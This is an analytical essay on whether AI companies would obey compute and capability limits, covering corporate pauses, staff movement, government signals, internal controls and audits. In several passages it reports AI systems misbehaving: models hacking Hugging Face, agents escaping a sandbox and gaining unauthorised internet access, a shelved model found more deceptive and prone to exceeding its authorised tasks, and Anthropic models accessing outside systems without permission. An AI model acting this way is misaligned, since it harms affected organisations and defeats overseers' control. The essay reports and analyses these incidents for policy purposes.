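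In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4 before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had approved them afterwards. The board's rule was private, and the public didn't learn of the breach until more than a year after it happened. The episode resembles the arms and export cases much more closely than Anthropic's published revisions do.

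### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI has also slowed its model training, which Karnofsky thought no company would do, but its reasons make the example hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the incident caught OpenAI's officials by surprise.

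On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Tests had also indicated that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

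Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Suspending its largest run was consistent with that rule, and is some of the best evidence that a frontier company will keep a costly promise. But Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, which would be sensible after a real break-in, or it could replace a rule just as that rule began to constrain the company.

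The first repairs failed, and in September OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company stopped training again. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that the September delay covered OpenAI's most powerful models. The delay came after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

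Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developers' intentions. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), cited reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

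Several things made these decisions easier than obeying a cap would be. Models that attack other companies expose OpenAI to lawsuits, and customers have little use for a model that deceives them, so the company was partly protecting itself. The Hugging Face break-in was public, and further break-ins would have invited regulation. OpenAI was also competing well at the time, and much of the evidence from other industries suggests that competitors who are behind are the most tempted to break the rules. A capability limit would require a company to stop when its model worked well and nothing had yet gone wrong.

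The pauses still had a cost, since in Gan's baseline, with a prize of $1 trillion, a company that falls two weeks behind its two rivals loses about $8 billion in expected value. OpenAI accepted a delay of at least two weeks without knowing whether anyone else would slow down, and then accepted another, which a company that cared only about winning would have been slower to do.

### Anthropic's delay

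On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's policy did not require it. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so the delay supports Karnofsky's claim that removing the promise did not mean Anthropic would go ahead regardless.

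The calculation used for OpenAI implies that falling six weeks behind would cost Anthropic about $23 billion. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion, as at its share sale, that added about $105 billion. Investors may have doubted that six weeks mattered, or liked that the company seemed careful. They may also have been reacting to that weekend's rumours, reported by Nolan, of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that investors automatically punish delay.

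Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. A six-week delay is consistent with that claim but tests it only slightly. Anthropic chose the delay's length, start date and ending conditions, and outsiders can't see how much other capability research continued during it. Nolan notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from people who work on AI safety. Days before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

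### What changes when the limit binds rivals too

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, in the same November essay, Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves to match. Until February, Anthropic had promised to do much the same by itself. The company therefore seems to object more to being the only one bound than to the limits themselves, as its stated reasons for version 3.0 suggest. A common rule would remove its objection that careless rivals would take over.

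A common rule would not remove the incentive to cheat. In Gan's model, a head start is valuable even if every competitor obeys, and perhaps more tempting when a company can be sure that the others are obeying. No voluntary promise has tested this, because no company has yet known that its rivals were bound. Companies' statements about what they would do under a common rule are useful, but a company gives up nothing by making them.

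A legal limit would probably change the form of misconduct as well. A company that finds its own promise too burdensome can amend it publicly and accept some criticism, so it has little reason to break it in secret. Few secret breaches are known, but this is therefore weak evidence that companies would obey a law they couldn't amend. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests when they could neither meet the standard nor change it. An AI company would first try to influence the rule or dispute its meaning, as companies do now. A formal procedure for appeals and revisions would give it a lawful way to do so and less excuse for evading the limit.

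The pressure on measurement that Karnofsky described would be almost the same under limits imposed from outside, because it came from the consequences of admitting that a model had crossed a line, whoever set the line. Legal penalties could make it stronger. A company would have to lie deliberately to misreport its compute under a cap, but staff applying a capability limit would have to judge ambiguous tests while knowing that one answer could stop the company's most important project. They could reach the convenient answer without anyone deciding to cheat, so someone whose job and shares don't depend on the result should make that judgement.

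## Evidence on staff, talent and government backing

Frontier companies compete for researchers almost as hard as for customers. A company might break a limit to keep its best people, but they could also refuse to help. Its managers would also have to guess how their government would react to a breach. Financial accounts and economic models provide little evidence about pressure from staff or government, so most of the evidence comes from hiring data, petitions, letters and speeches, often from people with a stake in persuading others.

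### Pay and movement between companies

In 2025 Meta tried to build a superintelligence team by hiring from its rivals. It offered Ruoming Pang, who had overseen Apple's AI models, hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and Apple declined to match the offer, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Reports of $100 million signing bonuses are less certain. Ning (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed the offers and called them cheap for the value at stake, while Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus. Less famous staff are expensive too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was paying base salaries above $400,000.

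Chinese salaries are lower but climbing. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top annual package at 20 million yuan, or $2.78 million. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪* describes packages above 100 million yuan for a handful of people at each company. Both reports rely on recruiters, who have reason to overstate pay.

High pay doesn't keep people for long. Ning cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a broader analysis by the British company Zeki Data, which used public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The table shows its results alongside retention rates that Fortune (2025) published from the venture capital firm SignalFire.

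| Company | Staff retained, SignalFire 2025 | Arrivals per departure, Zeki | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022, Zeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

A fast-growing company will have many arrivals per departure even if it is no better at keeping people. Anthropic's growth of 152 per cent in a year, with 22 hires for each departure, implies that it lost about 7 per cent of its starting research staff. OpenAI's figures imply a loss of about 21 per cent. These estimates are rough because the two columns cover different periods, but growth alone doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's advantage.

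SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Some may have preferred a company known for caution, but they may equally have wanted shares in the company whose value was rising fastest.

### How losing researchers could lead to a breach

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the reasons for the departures there included cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own approach.

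A company that obeyed a limit while a rival ignored it could lose on nearly all of these counts. Its researchers would run smaller experiments with weaker models, and its shares would probably do worse. Each researcher who left would slow the company further and make others more likely to leave. Managers who saw this starting might conclude they had to match the rival while they still had the staff to do it.

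When researchers leave for a rival, the rival also gains their knowledge. Wallstreetcn reports that job candidates sometimes reveal their employer's "recipe" in interviews. Chinese researchers use the word for the choices that go into a model, such as its size, the mix of training data and the tricks that make training work. A headhunter told Wallstreetcn that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. According to ChinaTechNews, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

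Still, raising pay is a cheaper way to keep staff than breaking a limit. If a company gave each of its 100 most important researchers an extra $50 million a year, it would spend $5 billion, less than a third of the $17 billion that a secret one-month lead was worth in the earlier example, with no risk of punishment. So talent alone would rarely justify a breach unless researchers wanted something money can't buy, as some do. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the startup she had co-founded, saying the role was affecting her health. According to Axios, The Information reported days later that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the research that a speed limit would restrict.

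A common rule would make rivals less attractive to researchers, because no law-abiding competitor could offer faster work. Researchers could still move to a country outside the agreement or start a company too small for the rule to cover. Many already leave to start companies. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, and David Silver, another DeepMind veteran, raised $1.1 billion in his startup's first funding round. A limit that applied only to the largest companies could send some of the best researchers to places that inspectors rarely visit.

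Staff turnover also makes a breach harder to hide. If 50 people know about a forbidden training run and each has a 7 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, as the Anthropic estimate implies, the chance that at least one leaves within six months is 1 − 0.93^25, or about 84 per cent. At OpenAI's departure rate, it is nearly 100 per cent. People who leave may say nothing, and confidentiality agreements encourage silence. But a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, so a competitor might well hear of a breach before any regulator did. That would shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model and make restraint easier to sustain.

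Managers could respond by telling fewer people. If only five knew that the run was illegal, the chance of one of them leaving within six months would fall to about 17 per cent. Most engineers on a large run work on one part of it and may not know the total compute.

Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of building models. A company that needed fewer researchers would have less reason to break a limit to keep them, but it would also have fewer people to persuade if it wanted to break one for another reason.

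### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to reverse a decision by the nonprofit board that legally controlled the company. The board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On November 17 it removed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

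Investors pressed for Altman's return. Three days after the dismissal, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal and now said he regretted it. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

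There is little evidence for the common view of these events as a defeat for caution. A law firm hired by OpenAI to review them concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things.

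The employees' motives are just as hard to separate. Many admired Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly. They also stood to lose money, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

The episode is relevant to who could enforce a limit inside a company. The directors had clear legal authority and still lost, largely because Microsoft's offer let the staff leave together and continue the same work there. A legal limit would also bind Microsoft, so employees couldn't simply move a forbidden project there. A board that stopped a project over a disputed reading of the rules would be in a weaker position, because the staff could again leave for a competitor if its lawyers read the rule more permissively.

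### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

Many employees of the same companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing.

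The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The total soon passed 1,200. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, remarks that SpaceXAI is absent and quotes a count that puts signatures at 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind.

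These are small, self-selected minorities. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or not seen the petition in time. Signing was also easier than in most disputes between staff and employers, because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed the petition. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The request also required no sacrifice from the signatories, since it left the pace of their own work unchanged. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused them of "softpedaling" a danger that many of them privately considered far worse.

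The petition is more informative about who might resist a breach than about how many would. The signatories include OpenAI's leads for pretraining systems and pretraining data, and a company would struggle to carry out a large forbidden training run without people in those jobs. Signing doesn't show that they would refuse an order to help with a breach, but a manager planning one would have to consider that they might.

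### Staff who challenge their employers

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the petition in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Coxon thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

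According to Curi, researchers have real influence over policy. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of OpenAI's researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped push OpenAI towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep top researchers, whereas the fear of losing talent to a faster rival would suggest doing the opposite.

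Much of this account depends on unnamed sources and on employees' view of their own importance. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company based its policies on what it was seeing in its technology. There were also limits to what the company would tolerate. At the start of October, it dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Resignations may make staff a weaker check on a company over time. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about an organisation's conduct leave first, the organisation loses the people most likely to complain. If cautious researchers leave a company that is speeding up, a later plan to break a limit will meet fewer objections.

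### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition for talent can make the whole industry safer. The second of the pacing essays describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, Amodei writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. Amodei calls this a Race to the Top and says people underestimate how strong it is.

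The mechanism is plausible, and the hiring figures show that Anthropic attracts people from its rivals. But the only evidence for how the rivals respond is the word of Amodei, who runs the company that the argument justifies. He doesn't name a practice that spread this way or compare it with practices that failed to spread. Axios also cites a source who says Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming for the money.

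Even if the claim is right, it applies best to conduct that candidates can see, such as whether a company publishes its safety tests or lets its researchers criticise it. Candidates can't tell from outside whether a company respects a waiting period on internal models, so one that secretly broke the rule would lose no recruits over it until somebody found out.

Amodei also acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, because it has more influence over the others, but that being in front speeds up the field.

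### Zarkesh's objection

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated November 26 and updated on December 1, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) says he believes this tension has already changed Anthropic. Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team there and left about three months before writing the letter. Zarkesh argues that staff who think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. In Zarkesh's view, it also gives them an incentive to think poorly of competitors, since the case for racing them is weaker if they seem decent.

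According to Zarkesh, Anthropic at first questioned whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped its promise to pause. Zarkesh concludes that Anthropic has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly. Anthropic declined to comment.

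The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how such distrust could raise the risk of disaster. In the earlier example, five teams that considered a rival's victory as bad as a disaster faced a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If they considered it half as bad, the chance would be 20 per cent.

Like Amodei's, Zarkesh's evidence is personal. The letter describes attitudes inside one company and can't show that those attitudes caused the changes in strategy, which also had commercial reasons. Having left over doubts, Zarkesh may want to see them confirmed. But Zarkesh also credits Anthropic for its outside evaluators and for delaying its next model, and admits to having shared the motivated reasoning the letter describes.

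Under a binding limit, this kind of conviction could matter more than greed. A company that cared only about profit would weigh the penalty against the gain, but managers who believed that a reckless competitor was about to win might accept almost any penalty, and might persuade conscientious staff to help them. Even a false belief that the competitor was cheating would be enough, which is one more reason inspectors should be able to show that a company is complying.

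### Why a company might expect forgiveness

A government that has agreed to a limit may still want its own companies to be ahead. It gains from threatening harsh punishment before a breach, but once the stronger model exists, punishing the company may mean giving up an advantage over a foreign rival. A company that foresees this will take the threat less seriously. Its expectation is plausible, since the United States lifted its ban on ZTE after three months even though ZTE was a foreign company.

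In Becker's condition, the hope of forgiveness lowers the probability of punishment that a company expects. If the company thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and, if caught, a 40 per cent chance of being forgiven, it expects a 30 per cent chance of punishment. The penalty needed to deter a breach worth $17 billion then rises from $34 billion to about $57 billion.

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the petition, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios.

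### Signals from Washington

President Trump has given companies reasons for both hope and fear. On September 14, 2026, two days after the leaders of the main AI companies endorsed a slower pace, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He responded to the companies' appeal with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. A manager who wanted to believe that the White House would overlook a breach would find strong support in these statements.

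Trump's later statements were less clear. By the end of September he had signed the accord on superintelligence with the companies, and the White House had taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). With access to American intelligence, the task force could look for breaches or help American companies stay ahead.

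In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These remarks suggest that he would accept limits that also held China back but has little enthusiasm for the enforcement they would need.

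His administration has been harsher on companies in its actions than in its language. In June it suspended Anthropic's two strongest models for several weeks, and officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. Nolan says these decisions involved few rules and little transparency. They still show that the US government will hold back an American company's best model during a race with China.

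The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the strongest evidence that a leading company can't count on government protection. After Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. According to Curi, Anthropic's researchers complicated its later efforts to reach a deal.

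In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

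The government punished Anthropic for restricting what the military could do with its models. The dispute did not involve a limit on compute or capability, so it is easy to draw the wrong lesson from it. A company could conclude that Washington is willing to hurt a national champion, or that being useful to the government is the best protection. On the second view, secretly building a stronger model might look like a way to earn forgiveness.

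### Signals from Beijing

The Chinese government also tells companies that their country should lead in AI. Its 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. Many observers took the meeting as a sign of renewed favour for the technology industry.

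The official Chinese reaction to the American calls for a slowdown was hostile. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, attributed them to a wish to preserve market dominance and American technological power. The Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The newspaper drew support from David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who had called the companies' proposal an attempt at regulatory capture. Sacks also dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Global Times' English edition is written largely for foreigners, so the article is weak evidence of what officials tell Chinese developers.

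Beijing's treatment of three of its own technology companies, all national champions, is a clearer warning. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. They also ordered app stores to remove Didi's ride-hailing app days after the company listed in New York, and later fined it $1.2 billion. A Chinese company that embarrassed the country's leaders by breaking an agreement they had signed would be taking a serious risk.

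China's AI rules are less relevant to a secret training run. Since 2023 companies have had to follow content and security rules for AI services offered to the public, but those rules exempt research and internal use. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would give the state more power over AI exports but would not limit what a company may build in China.

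Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Beijing had approved a breach by a company in China. The more control Beijing has over its companies, the more likely other governments are to assume that it approved what they do, and the more reason it has to prevent breaches it doesn't want.

### Whether the signals would survive a treaty

These signals all come from a time when neither government had accepted a limit. A government that had accepted one would have more to lose from a breach, because the other side might resume its own training and foreign leaders would suspect the breach was deliberate. Trump's condition for accepting guardrails, that they shouldn't leave the United States far behind, would also be easier to meet if China were bound by the same rule and inspectors could confirm it was complying.

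However, the wish to win would remain, and many of the officials who had expressed it would still be in office. They would probably be more willing to punish an American company for a breach if they believed that China was obeying the treaty, because the breach would then threaten an agreement they valued. If they suspected that China was cheating, the treaty would already be under strain, and they might be more likely to forgive the same breach because they saw it as useful insurance.

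A company might also expect the treaty to end. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, three years after concluding it, and withdrew from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it. Managers who think the next president will abandon the limit might be tempted to start a secret project that takes a year, since nobody may want to punish them for breaking a rule that no longer exists.

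Governments could make themselves less likely to forgive a breach by limiting their own freedom to do so. They could write penalties into law, leave prosecution to an independent authority and promise never to buy or use a model trained in breach of the limits. That promise would reduce what a government could gain by ignoring a breach. But it would be hard to keep in a crisis, and a company that believed its model was important enough might still expect an exception.

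## Controls on training runs inside the company

Controls inside the company could stop a forbidden training run before it produces a stronger model. Even a harsh punishment comes after the breach, when officials may already be tempted to keep that model. The controls make a run depend on people in several departments, so a breach requires all of them to help or at least stay silent. Their weakness is that most of those people answer to the same chief executive.

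### One run, from forecast to use

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP and a research team wants to train a model just under the cap. (The figures are illustrative.) The model has 300 billion parameters and will be pretrained on 40 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb pretraining takes 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The team plans another 1.8 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which brings its forecast to 9 × 10^25, a tenth below the cap. On chips like the H100 running at about 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would take 62.5 million chip-hours, or 87 days on 30,000 chips.

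The people who write the forecast have good reason to keep it low. They could leave out the compute that an older model uses to produce training data, or treat the reinforcement learning as a separate project. The head of research, who has to answer for it if a rival's model is better, would feel the competition for customers strongly and could tell them to do so. A forecast can't prevent this, but it puts the team's numbers and assumptions in writing before the run starts, so everyone else can check the run against them.

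Someone outside the research team then decides whether the run may go ahead, and the staff who allocate chips release none without that approval. Banks separate duties in much the same way. Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement at Barings' futures office in Singapore, which allowed him to hide losses until they reached £827 million and ruined the bank in 1995.

A compliance chief can stop a research team but not the chief executive, who can overrule the decision or appoint someone more obliging. The compliance chief would also hear that refusing a training run might drive the best researchers to a competitor. An outside agency would face neither pressure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* provides for an international body that can authorise AI development. If a project exceeds the treaty's limits without that body's authorisation, the parties must assume that its aim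 is superintelligence, so a company could not defend itself by claiming a more modest aim. If a national regulator gave the approval instead, colleagues who wanted the country to stay ahead would put pressure on the official in charge.

Once the run starts, the company's scheduling software records which chips work on which job, and for how long. An auditor can compare that record with the cloud and electricity bills. If the team secretly trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the cap, it would need 139 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the cloud bill would be $278 million instead of $125 million, and at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would use 194 gigawatt-hours instead of 88.

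An auditor would easily notice that difference in the bills for the data centre concerned, but not in company totals. Anthropic spent an average of about $4.9 billion a quarter on compute for research and development in early 2026, so an extra $153 million would have added 3 per cent. The larger bill could also be innocent, because an honest run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would cost just as much if the chips had averaged 18 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40. An inspector would need technical evidence to tell which had happened. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggested that companies save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that an inspector could rerun short stretches and check that each copy leads to the next.

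An administrator of the scheduling software could mislabel a job, but someone would still have to explain the cloud bills. That would take an executive with authority over both engineering and finance, or the cooperation of the finance chief, who faces the most direct pressure from investors' expectations. Altering the bills is harder, because another company issues them. This protection is weaker at Google and SpaceX, which don't depend on a cloud provider's invoice.

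Reinforcement learning has no natural end, so the run may well use more compute than forecast. In the example, 30,000 chips would use up the remaining tenth of the cap in less than ten days, so a monthly review could easily come too late. It would be safer for the software to stop the job when it has used its approved compute and require a new approval to restart it. By the time the job stops, the company will have spent $125 million, the model may still be improving, and the sales staff may have promised it to customers.

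Breaches are probably more likely when a run overshoots its forecast than when it starts, because by then staff only have to propose a few more days of training for a permitted model. Boeing's managers approved each expansion of MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, separately. To avoid the same mistake, reviewers should reassess the whole run each time it grows, not just the latest increase. Anyone who can raise the compute budget in the software can override a stop, so raising it should require two people from different departments.

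Even after a lawful training run, someone has to decide whether staff may use the finished model, because a waiting period or a capability limit may still apply. Until then, only the people testing the model should have access to it. The American government may be planning something similar. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes an unpublished federal framework that reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use.

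The head of research could ask for an exception, and the chief executive could grant one. Both would feel pressure from rivals who might already be using their own new models for research, and from researchers who want the best tools. The breach would be hard to hide if thousands of employees started using a model early, but easier if a small team used it for research through automated agents.

### The White House Accord

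The largest American companies have already agreed to a system of controls, but not to a limit for it to enforce. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord's title suggests more than the accord contains.

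The accord is two pages long, including the signatures, and sets out four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them in detail:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
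- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Some of the accord's wording reflects recent accidents. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), companies are to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino notes that by then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

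The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. Gan observes that it has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

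Under audits of its controls, a company could train a model of any size and still comply, as long as those controls worked. Such audits might encourage extra safety work. In Gan's racing model, that work lowers the chance of catastrophe, but the chance stays above one half unless a common rule also limits speed.

Critics have focused on the auditing. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is fair.

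The best evidence on whether auditors report honestly when the companies they check choose and pay them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

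An AI company's compute is harder to audit than emissions from a chimney, but the conflict of interest is the same when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. A government that adopted a limit could keep the accord's four layers, add compute records to what the auditors examine, and have someone other than the company choose and pay the external auditor.

### Embedded evaluators

An auditor who visits once a year could miss an 87-day training run, but embedded evaluators are meant to be there while it happens. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of them on an ongoing basis. The team is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of who might do the work.

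Amodei says that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November and that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The second claim is generous, because the accord's external auditor has to judge whether controls work, which someone could do from documents and a few interviews. By signing it, the other five companies promised less than Anthropic had.

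In the example, an evaluator with an employee's access could read the forecast, attend the approval meeting and check the job records every day. Engineers could also mention in conversation that a run had not stopped when it should have. This could cut the detection lag from months to days, provided that the evaluator can tell someone outside the company. Evaluators are no use against a breach that management ordered if they may report it only to management, or if the company can edit their findings before publication or end their contract when it dislikes the findings. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it, as it did its promise to pause.

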